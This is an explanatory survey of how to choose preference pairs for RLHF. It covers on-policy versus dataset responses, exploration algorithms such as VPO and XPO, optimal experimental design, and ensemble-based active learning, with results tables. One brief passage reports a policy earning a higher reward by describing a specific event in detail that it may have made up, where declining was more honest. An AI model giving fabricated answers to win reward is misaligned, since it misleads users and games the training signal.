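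$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$$

The 2 corresponds to uniformly sampled pairs, and the exponential terms correspond to pairs with one high-reward and one low-reward response. A mixed sampler draws both kinds of pair. Since nobody knows the true rewards, the practical version uses the policy's implicit rewards instead.

These rates are per training step, not per label. The proofs assume that each response has its own parameter and that the exact preference probability of every pair is known, which would take unlimited labels. They don't show that clear contrasts are a better use of a labelling budget.

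For language models, Shi and colleagues draw both responses in some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates its differences from the reference model, and the other comes from a blend of the policy and the reference model. The table gives win rates against the reference model on held-out prompts after three rounds, averaged over three runs.

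| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model for both | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy for both | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Current policy and reference model | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Switching from the reference model's responses to the current policy's produced most of the gain. The mixed sampler added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, where its standard deviation between runs was 1.7. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so another judge needs to confirm these small gains.

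### Exploring deliberately

Some of the best responses may be so unlikely under a policy that sampling from it will rarely find them. Some algorithms, including VPO, XPO and SELM, therefore encourage exploration. Among the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, they favour those under which the best policy would score highest relative to a fixed comparison policy. This pushes the policy towards responses with uncertain rewards. However, a label reduces uncertainty only about the difference in reward between the two responses in the pair. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that these algorithms can keep choosing pairs whose labels don't reduce the uncertainty that matters most.

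In Li and Yan's first example, response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. The comparison policy mostly writes A. If A is missing from the first pair, VPO has no data on how B and C compare with A, and its bonus for uncertainty favors B and C. But VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it keeps comparing B with C. The chance that the policy writes A in the next round is at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward that the model allows. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, Li and Yan's proof gives at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from optimal for about 11,000 rounds.

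XPO and SELM, as Li and Yan interpret them, compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. This fails when the reference model mostly writes bad responses, because the policy's response wins nearly every time and the labels don't show which of two good candidates is better. The proven harm here is much smaller, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

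Li and Yan propose comparing the current policy with the one from the previous round and measuring the exploration bonus relative to the latest policy, so that the comparison improves as the policy does. Their bound on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ for $\beta=0.1$. Earlier bounds grew slightly more slowly, as $\sqrt{T}$, but included factors exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$. Li and Yan's bound avoids those factors, though it still grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Their analysis leaves out prompts, and they report no experiments.

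Ordinary on-policy sampling may not need a bonus. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that each batch of on-policy labels moves the policy towards better responses, so the next batch covers those responses better. With a fixed reference model, the error falls only as $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ labels, where $C$ measures how poorly that model covers the best policy. Li and Yan's examples don't contradict this, because they concern algorithms with a bonus. Comparing successive versions of a policy is easy to try, and Anthropic already had several deployed at once when it collected its comparisons.

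### When a model's own responses don't help

So far, the theory mostly favours on-policy responses. But Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice?* that for some models, on-policy responses work worse than an existing dataset.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each from a pool of language models. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. Sun and colleagues then trained three models with DPO for two rounds, trying every order of the two sources. Of these, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 had been through only SFT. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

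| Pairs used for training | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 always gained more from training on its own responses than on the dataset. Zephyr gained more from the dataset at first, but after one round on it, a round on its own responses added 12.5 points, while another round on the dataset added only 3. Zephyr scored 14 points lower after two rounds on its own responses than after a round on the dataset followed by a round on its own responses. Phi-2 got worse when it started with its own responses, and the dataset barely improved it.

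Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In "preference injection", a weak model rarely writes a good response, so it benefits from varied pairs from which it can learn what people prefer. In "preference fine-tuning", the model can already write good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. They measured variety narrowly, as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's.

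That pattern fits the two stages, but quality can't be the only thing that mattered in the second round. Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, more than Llama-3's, even though Llama-3 had the higher AlpacaEval score at that point (24.59 against 20.77). Using on-policy responses seems to have helped too.

To find out which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues propose a boundary test:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the policy and two from the existing dataset.
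2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons.
3. Train on the dataset if its responses win more often overall, and otherwise on the policy's own.

Before any training, the policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After one off-policy round, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, a correct sign that it was time to switch to on-policy responses.

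With DPO, the test picked the better source in eight of the nine decisions for the three models. It was also right in all six decisions for two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. However, Llama-3 favoured its own responses every time, and the three weakest models favoured the dataset every time. Only Zephyr switched, so the claim that a model moves from one stage to the other depends on a single model. The weakest models also score so low that sampling error matters. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, and many of the differences for these models are smaller than that.

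The test's one wrong decision was for Zephyr after on-policy training. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, so the test favored them, but training on the dataset's responses then added 8.5 points, while training on Zephyr's own added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% under a different procedure based on GPT-4. But the test is meant to detect low quality, so the result suggests that PairRM isn't always reliable. The test also failed in one case with SLiC-HF, another preference-training method. It recommended on-policy pairs for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, and the model's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

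### Letting a stronger model start the response

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) have a stronger model write the first few tokens of each response and the policy write the rest. They sample five responses to each prompt this way, and a reward model pairs the best with the worst. The table compares this with responses written entirely by the policy or entirely by the stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. AE is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and AH is the win rate on Arena-Hard.

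| Who wrote the responses | Llama-3-8B: AE | Llama-3-8B: AH | Gemma-2-9B: AE | Gemma-2-9B: AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Stronger model | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Policy | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Stronger model, then policy | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Wang and colleagues also measured how typical each response was of the policy, on a scale where the policy's own responses score around 1. With Gemma-2 as the policy, its own responses scored 0.91, Qwen's 0.54 and the combined ones 0.90. The average reward was 0.147 for Gemma-2's own responses, 0.150 for the combined ones and 0.151 for Qwen's. Starting a response with a few tokens from the stronger model therefore gained most of that model's advantage in reward while keeping the response nearly on-policy. Prefixes of two to ten tokens worked best.

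The comparison slightly favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for it but used published settings for on-policy training. A higher reward also doesn't always mean a better response. In one of their examples, the policy declined a request for a specific event. With the prefix "A few years ago", it described an event in detail and received a higher reward, although declining was more honest if the model made the event up.

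These results partly agree with Sun and colleagues'. Mistral-7B with only SFT learned more from Qwen's responses than from its own, just as Zephyr learned more from UltraFeedback's responses than from its own. Zephyr is also built on Mistral-7B, though, so this is a weak independent check. Llama-3 again learned more from its own responses, but the advantage was only 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.3 in Sun and colleagues' first round. A better off-policy source may explain the smaller gap, although the reward models and sampling methods also differed.

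Wang and colleagues' results are also evidence against the boundary test. Qwen's responses had higher average rewards than those of Llama-3 and Gemma-2, so a test based on which source wins more comparisons would probably have favored Qwen's. Yet Llama-3 and Gemma-2 each learned at least as much from their own responses. Once a model has had preference training, stronger responses from another model are apparently not enough reason to use them.

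### When to switch source

Taken together, the experiments support the following rule:

- If the policy has already had preference training, use its own responses, perhaps with a short prefix from a stronger model.
- If it has only had SFT, compare its responses with those from the other source. If it clearly loses, spend the first round of labels on the other source.
- Repeat the comparison after each round, and switch to the policy's own responses when they stop losing.

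Annotators should make these comparisons if they will also label the training pairs, because a reward model may rank the two sources differently. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts and 8,000 comparisons, which a small model can label cheaply. Having humans label them all would cost over $10,000 at $1.30 each. One comparison on each of 400 prompts would cost $520 and take 33 hours at five minutes each. The standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish Zephyr's initial 40% from 50%, but not the 47% that Qwen2.5-1.5B reached after an off-policy round.

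When on-policy and off-policy pairs perform about equally well, mixing them is a reasonable choice. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a mixture beat either source alone. On-policy pairs worked better for mathematics and coding, and off-policy pairs worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A developer whose prompts include both kinds of task should therefore compare the sources separately for each kind.

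The comparison measures only which source writes better responses, but not whether the policy's two responses differ enough to be worth labelling. The rule also comes from experiments on models with at most 9 billion parameters, trained on labels from other models. It doesn't help a developer whose policy is already the best model available. That developer can only choose between the policy's current and earlier versions, or add weaker models for variety.

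## Choosing pairs by optimal experimental design

Once the models have written their responses, the developer can use optimal experimental design to choose which pairs to label. This branch of statistics deals with which measurements to take when each one is expensive. For preference labels, that means choosing the pairs whose labels together should give the most precise estimate of the reward. The simplest form requires no existing labels, so the developer can choose a whole batch before the annotators begin.

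### The information matrix

The method assumes the same linear reward, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, as Liu and colleagues' calculation of what can be learned from one label. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ features, usually taken from the last hidden layer of a language model. The difference in reward between two responses is $\eta^\top z$, where $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$, so the method represents each pair by $z$ alone. It therefore treats pairs with the same $z$ as interchangeable, even if they are about different topics.

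In this notation, a label on pair $z_i$ contributes the information $w_i z_i z_i^\top$, with $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$. Adding up the contributions of all the labelled pairs gives the information matrix:

$$M=\sum_i w_i\,z_i z_i^\top$$

With enough labels, the estimated reward difference for any pair $z$ has a variance of about $z^\top M^{-1}z$. The variance is small if the labelled pairs cover $z$'s direction, and large otherwise.

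The values of $\eta$ that fit the labels reasonably well form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$. A D-optimal design maximizes $\det M$, which minimizes this volume. The chosen pairs must also vary enough to cover every direction. If they all miss one, the ellipsoid is infinitely long in that direction and the determinant is zero, however many labels cover the others.

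### A budget of two labels

Suppose the first feature measures politeness and the second accuracy, and that the developer can afford labels for two of three pairs:

$$z_1=(1,0),\qquad z_2=(0.8,0.6),\qquad z_3=(0,1)$$

The responses in pair 1 differ only in politeness, those in pair 2 in both politeness and accuracy, and those in pair 3 only in accuracy. If we ignore the weights $w_i$, the determinant for two labels is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. If annotators care only about accuracy, with $\eta=(0,4)$, the reward differences are 0, 2.4 and 4, and the weights are 0.25, 0.076 and 0.018.

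| Pairs labelled | Determinant without weights | Determinant with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.0069 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.0044 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.0009 |

Without weights, the best choice is pairs 1 and 3, which are at right angles. With weights, it is pairs 1 and 2. Annotators would agree 98% of the time on pair 3, so the developer is unlikely to learn anything new from its label. Pair 2 measures accuracy less directly, but its label is somewhat harder to predict.

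The developer can only estimate these weights, and a bad estimate of the reward can be worse than none. Someone who wrongly believed that annotators cared only about politeness, with $\eta=(4,0)$, would calculate that pairs 2 and 3 were best, but their true determinant is an eighth of the best one. Ignoring the weights would have achieved about two thirds of the best determinant.

### From two labels to thousands

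For a larger budget, it is easier to choose the share $\pi(z)$ of the labels that each candidate pair receives. Leaving out the weights, the information matrix per label is $V(\pi)=\sum_z\pi(z)\,zz^\top$. After $n$ labels, the variance for a pair is proportional to $z^\top V(\pi)^{-1}z/n$. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest of these variances, or equivalently

$$g(\pi)=\max_z\; z^\top V(\pi)^{-1}z$$

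In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same. A design maximizes $\det V(\pi)$ exactly when it minimizes $g(\pi)$, which happens exactly when $g(\pi)=d$. The average of $z^\top V(\pi)^{-1}z$, weighted by the shares, is always $d$, so the largest value, $g(\pi)$, can't be lower than $d$. It equals $d$ only if every pair the design uses has the value $d$. The theorem also guarantees that some optimal design uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, however many candidates there are.

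In the example, giving half the labels to pair 1 and half to pair 3 produces a value of 2 for all three pairs, so this design is optimal. Random selection gives each pair a third of the labels, and the values are 2.04, 1.5 and 2.46. It therefore needs 23% more labels than the optimal design to reach the same worst-case value, but only 6% more to reach the same ellipse area.

The difference can be far larger when some direction is rare. If 9,999 of 10,000 candidates are $(1,0)$ and one is $(0,1)$, $g$ is 10,000 for random selection and 2 for the optimal design, so random selection would need 5,000 times as many labels for the same worst case.

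*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends the theorem to annotators who rank a list of $K$ responses instead of comparing two. A matrix $A$ replaces $z$, and its columns are the feature differences between all pairs in the list. The value for a list is the sum of $z^\top V^{-1}z$ over those columns, and the optimum is still $d$.

### Computing a design

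The simplest algorithm is greedy and adds one pair at a time:

1. Start with $M=\gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a small number that ensures $M$ has an inverse.
2. For each candidate pair, compute $w\,z^\top M^{-1}z$.
3. Choose the pair with the highest value and add $w\,zz^\top$ to $M$.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

This works because $\det(M+w\,zz^\top)=\det(M)\,(1+w\,z^\top M^{-1}z)$. The pair that increases the determinant most is the one with the largest product of its weight, $w$, and the uncertainty in its reward difference, $z^\top M^{-1}z$. The weight would also depend on the annotator's reliability, so the same rule can rank combinations of annotator and pair.

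*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this algorithm to DPO. It assumes a log-linear policy, meaning that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\phi(x,y)^\top\theta}$, with $\phi$ taken from the model's last hidden layer. The information from a pair is then $\beta^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $p$ is computed from the implicit rewards. The paper's method, ADPO, estimates $p$ from the labels collected so far. To save computation, it refits the policy only when the number of labels has doubled, and searches only 256 random candidates at each step.

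In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use a similar rule, APO, to choose the prompt and both responses together. It picks the pair with the largest $z^\top M^{-1}z$. The version they analyse includes the weights in $M$ but doesn't apply one to the new pair. The version they run on language models drops the weights and selects pairs in batches. It doesn't update $M$ until a batch is complete, so it can fill the batch with near-copies of the same pair.

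Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose the whole dataset before collecting any labels. They use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which adjusts the shares $\pi(z)$:

1. Give every candidate an equal share.
2. Find the pair with the largest $z^\top V(\pi)^{-1}z$.
3. Move some of the total share to that pair, choosing the amount that increases $\log\det V(\pi)$ the most.
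4. Repeat until the largest value is close to $d$, which the equivalence theorem identifies as the optimum.

In the two-feature example, the first step would move labels towards pair 3, whose value is 2.46.

Frank–Wolfe scans every candidate at each step, which becomes impractical when annotators rank long lists, since 100 responses make 4,950 pairs but about 17 trillion sets of ten. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) scan only a random sample at each step. According to their proof, sampling could multiply the number of steps by the ratio of candidates to sample size, but they saw no such slowdown in practice. With 161,700 candidate sets of three responses, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a large server, and about 100 steps were usually enough.

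### What the bounds guarantee

All five papers prove that the error shrinks as labels accumulate. They all assume that the reward (or, for DPO, the log-probability) is linear in known features, that the features and weights have limited size, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to lists. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Paper | What it bounds | Bound after $n$ labels | Further conditions |
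|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Squared errors in reward differences, summed over the worst list | $K^6d^2/n$ | Annotators can rank the same list repeatedly |
| Scheid and colleagues | Reward lost on the worst prompt | $d/\sqrt n$ | $n\ge d^2$, and all candidates known in advance |
| Das and colleagues | Reward lost on the worst prompt | $d\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ | A new estimate after every label |
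| Thekumparampil and colleagues | Squared errors summed over all pairs of $N$ responses | $N^2K^4d^2/n$ | Labels follow the exact optimal design |
| Kveton and colleagues | Largest error in a pair's log-odds under DPO | $d/\sqrt n$ | Each pair labelled once, and sufficiently diverse candidates |

For pairs, the squared bounds also give an error of about $d/\sqrt n$. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and so does keeping it constant when the number of features doubles.

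The constant $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ that the assumptions allow. If reward differences can reach 4, $\kappa$ is about 57, and the number of labels needed for a given error grows by the same factor. Scheid and colleagues avoid $\kappa$ by assuming that reward differences never exceed 2. This assumption rules out any pair on which annotators would agree more than 88% of the time.

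Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any selection method, some reward and set of candidates make the loss at least $de^{-5}/(4\sqrt n)$, provided that $d\ge16$ and $n\ge d^2$, so no method can beat the $d/\sqrt n$ rate in the worst case. But the constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000, so the bounds are little help in deciding how many labels to buy. With 36 features, it takes more than four million labels for the upper bound on the expected loss to fall below 2, the largest possible loss under their assumptions.

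### When random selection provably fails

The bounds show that designed datasets eventually work, but they don't show that random ones do worse. Das and colleagues construct a case where random ones do worse. Out of $N$ prompts, all but one have the feature difference $(1,0)$, and the last has $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first response is better by $\alpha/2$ for every prompt. If the labelled sample misses the last prompt and every label favours the better response, the best-fitting weights of the same length are $(\alpha,0)$. These weights pick the better response for every prompt except the last.

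With $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$, this happens with probability at least $1-2T/N$ for $T$ labels, which is 98% for 10,000 prompts and 100 labels. A greedy design would avoid the mistake, because after one label on an ordinary prompt, the unusual prompt has the most uncertain reward difference.

The result is correct but narrow. Das and colleagues measure a policy by its worst prompt, where it loses about 9.2 units of reward in this example. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. Their bound is also of little use here, since $\kappa$ would be about 100 million. Mukherjee and colleagues also use an example, in which only one list reveals a particular feature, to argue that random selection can't achieve their rate. In both cases, random selection fails because something important is rare. If the candidates already vary evenly in all directions, there is much less to gain from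 choosing pairs by optimal design.

### Tests with simulated and existing labels

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their design on 2,000 questions from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, each with two answers. With 300 labels, it ranked the answers as well as the best alternatives, including random selection, did with 1,000. They also tested it on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset with several models' answers to each question. There, it needed 150 rankings of five answers to match APO's results with 500.

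These savings come from favourable conditions. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the text to 36 features for the Anthropic data and 100 for Nectar, fitted a linear reward to the existing preferences, and used that reward to simulate the labels. The linear model was therefore exactly right, which it won't be for real annotators. They also scored the rankings on the same questions the design could choose from.

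They also used simulated labels to test whether weights estimated partway through are worth using. Each method had 500 comparisons. The weighted versions chose the first 100 to 400 with the unweighted design, estimated the reward, and chose the rest with a weighted design.

| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Weighted after 100 labels | 100.4 | 0.142 |
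| Weighted after 200 labels | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Weighted after 300 labels | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Weighted after 400 labels | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Weighted with the true reward | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Knowing the reward exactly would have helped considerably, but estimates from 100 or 200 labels did real harm, as in the example where the developer guessed the wrong $\eta$. Switching later gave slightly better rankings than the unweighted design, but the difference was little more than the standard errors.

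Kveton and colleagues used many more labels and got better results from weighting. They turned an image-classification dataset into 65,536 simulated comparisons with 384 features and tested budgets of up to 32,768 labels. ADPO's maximum error was never higher than that of random selection or APO, and with larger budgets ADPO beat both on every measure. A plausible reason for the difference from Mukherjee and colleagues' test is that the estimates were better, since ADPO had 85 labels per feature at the top budget, compared with 14 in that test.

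The advantage mostly disappeared on real language models. Kveton and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 with DPO on subsets of 5,000 Nectar pairs. At larger budgets, ADPO was only among the best three of five methods, and the methods showed no clear pattern in how accurately their policies identified the better response. A variant called ADPO+ had the best average margin between winner and loser and the best logistic loss. But ADPO+ estimates its weights from the labels of all 5,000 pairs before choosing a subset, so it reduces training time without reducing labelling.

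Das and colleagues report larger gains. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to label a pool of 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs, also chosen by APO, beat one trained with the random 40% by 60 to 40. This is an easy case, because sentiment is about as close to a single linear feature as a preference can get.

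Das and colleagues ran their second test with Gemma-2b on Anthropic's dataset. With 2,000 labels each, the policy based on APO again won 60 to 40 when scored by a separate reward model. However, they had assembled the pool so that the choice of pairs would matter. They sorted the pairs by reward difference and took 4,500 of about 7,500 pairs with a small difference, but only 1,000 of about 3,300 with a large one. We therefore can't infer from this result how much APO would gain on the unmodified dataset.

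Thekumparampil and colleagues tested their design on two datasets, using existing rankings of 100 search results for a question. It produced better rankings than random selection for every list length they tried. The existing rankings contained no noise, and search relevance is an easier target than a preference between two fluent answers. None of the five papers collected new labels from annotators.

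### Where language models depart from the assumptions

*Fixed features.* A model's last hidden layer has thousands of features, far too many for the bounds to be useful. Kveton and colleagues used 4,096 features with Llama and Phi-3. Even if annotators labelled all 5,000 pairs, $d/\sqrt n$ would be 58, while the paper's assumptions already limit the error to 2. The condition $n\ge d^2$ in Scheid and colleagues' theorem would require nearly 17 million labels. Projecting the features down to 36, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, makes these numbers manageable but may discard the information that distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

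Training also changes the features. A design based on the SFT model's hidden layer can treat two pairs as redundant even though the policy, a few thousand steps later, represents them quite differently. Recomputing the features before each round of labelling would reduce this problem. For DPO, treating the policy as log-linear in a single list of features is a further approximation, because a language model writes one token at a time and the probability of a whole response is a product of many token probabilities.

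An optimal design assumes that the linear model is correct, because it uses the model to infer the reward differences it doesn't measure. In the two-feature example, the unweighted design labels only pairs 1 and 3 and infers the reward difference for pair 2 as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. If annotators dislike answers that are both polite and accurate, perhaps because they sound smug, the labels on pairs 1 and 3 won't reveal it. Random selection would use a third of its labels on pair 2 and expose the mistake, so including some randomly chosen pairs in every batch is a sensible precaution. Das and colleagues extend their method to more general reward functions, but their experiments use the linear version.

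Unweighted designs also tend to select pairs with large feature differences. A broken or off-topic response can look very different from a normal one, so annotators may spend time just confirming that it is worse. The weight $p(1-p)$ should prevent this, but only once the reward estimate is good enough to give the broken response a clearly lower reward.

*A known set of candidates.* Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee success if prompts arrive one at a time and the later ones are unknown. In their example, the responses to every prompt except the last differ only in the first feature, but the reward depends only on the second, so every label before the last is a coin flip. Developers usually have their prompts in advance, but not the responses that later versions of the policy will write.

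*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) covers the case where a policy has to generate the candidates. The basic algorithm draws a random reward function from those still plausible, trains a policy on it, and compares the result with the previous policy's behaviour. The total reward lost over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, assuming that the training step finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it is given. A second version collects a batch of pairs and uses a greedy design to choose which ones to label. The paper reports similar performance with far fewer labels. A developer could do the same with a language model by sampling responses from the current policy, using the design to choose a batch to label, and repeating when the labels come back.

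Most of these designs also let annotators label the same pair many times and assume that their errors are independent. A person asked twice will mostly repeat the answer they remember, so the repeats would have to go to different people. Kveton and colleagues allow only one label per pair, which requires them to assume that the remaining candidates are always nearly as informative as those already used. They don't show how large the difference is.

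*Worst-case error.* A G-optimal design minimizes uncertainty about the reward difference for the most uncertain pair, which may be one that users almost never see. If average quality matters more, the developer could weight prompts by how often they occur, though the equivalence theorem would no longer apply directly. For safety, the worst case may well be the right target, since a bad response to a rare prompt can do the most damage.

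A developer can check how much a design could help before buying any labels, by computing $g$ for random selection from the actual candidates and dividing it by $d$. If the linear model holds, this ratio is how many times more labels random selection would need to reach the same worst-case error as the optimal design. It was 1.23 for the three pairs and 5,000 for the pool with one unusual pair. If the ratio is close to 1, the unweighted design would help little. If it is large, the pairs responsible are worth reading, because they could be rare requests that the policy needs to handle or broken responses that nobody needs to label.

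## Choosing pairs by a reward model's uncertainty

An optimal design uses a linear model with fixed features to predict which labels would be informative. Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same labels and choose the pairs on which their predictions differ most. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure reward uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant method in RLHF. Ensembles don't require a linear reward, but they need some labels to start with, because the predictions of untrained models differ at random.

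### What disagreement measures

Suppose that an ensemble has $K$ members, that member $k$ gives response $y_1$ a probability $p_k$ of winning, and that the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$. The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)+\frac1K\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The first part is the randomness that the members expect in people's answers, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the variance between the members, which measures epistemic uncertainty. Take two pairs and an ensemble of ten:

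| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | All 0.5 | Five at 0.1, five at 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.16 |
| Information from one label | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

On pair B, a win for $y_1$ is nine times as likely under half the ensemble members as under the other half, so one label is strong evidence about which half to believe. A label on pair A can't show which members are right, because it is equally likely under all of them. A single reward model that predicted 0.5 for both pairs would give no reason to choose one over the other.

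The last row of the table is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Selecting pairs by this quantity is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). Other methods select by the variance between members. *AERO* (2026) first discards pairs with a high average entropy, such as pair A, and then selects by variance.

The uncertainty measure should capture disagreement about the pair rather than about each response separately. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the standard deviation of each response's reward across the ensemble. But two members of the ensemble can give each response very different rewards and still predict the same label, because the label depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Measuring the variance of the predicted preference across the ensemble avoids this problem.

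### A mixed early record

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models to choose which short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games people should compare. They trained each model on a different random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions had the highest variance.

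They tested the rule by replacing it with random selection, using simulated labels. Selecting by variance helped on some tasks and hurt performance on others. Gleave and Irving later counted an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks. Collecting all the labels at the start of training greatly hurt performance. In Pong, for example, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

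Gleave and Irving applied the idea to language models, using existing comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each member of the ensemble, they copied a model with 417 million parameters, gave the copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole copy on a random half of the labels. At each step they drew 16 comparisons and revealed the label of the one that a selection rule ranked highest. One rule ranked comparisons by the variance between members. Another, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and then chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. A third chose the comparison whose prediction was closest to 50%. After 4,096 labels, none of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection in tests with five random seeds.

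Gleave and Irving suspect that the third rule failed because aleatoric uncertainty varies greatly between summaries, so many of the pairs with the closest predictions are ones that people disagree about. Selecting by variance should avoid such pairs, so they tested whether variance predicted the ensemble's errors. They trained a separate model on all the labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. A correlation of 0.36 means that variance explained about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its variance was a poor guide to which of them were wrong.

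Gleave and Irving think the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues had trained theirs from scratch. Gleave and Irving suggested that thousands of members might be enough, or several separately pretrained models. They also noted that summarization is a narrow task, on which random selection may be hard to beat.

### Many small heads on one model

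Using thousands of complete language models would take far too much compute. It takes less to compute the last hidden layer once and pass it to many small networks, called heads, that each produce a reward. This is a simple form of epistemic neural network, a network with an extra input that selects one of many plausible reward functions. To keep the heads different, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) penalizes each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. Heads that make similar predictions on the labelled pairs can then still make different predictions on other pairs.

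Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used ten such heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 responses, and a rule chose two of them for a simulated annotator to compare. They tested four rules:

- *Passive exploration* takes two responses at random.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours responses with a high reward under a single reward model.
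- *Infomax* takes the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference.
- *Double Thompson sampling* picks two heads at random and takes the response that each one scores highest, drawing again if they coincide.

Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passive labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax can waste labels on refining the reward estimate for a response already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only responses that at least one head ranks first.

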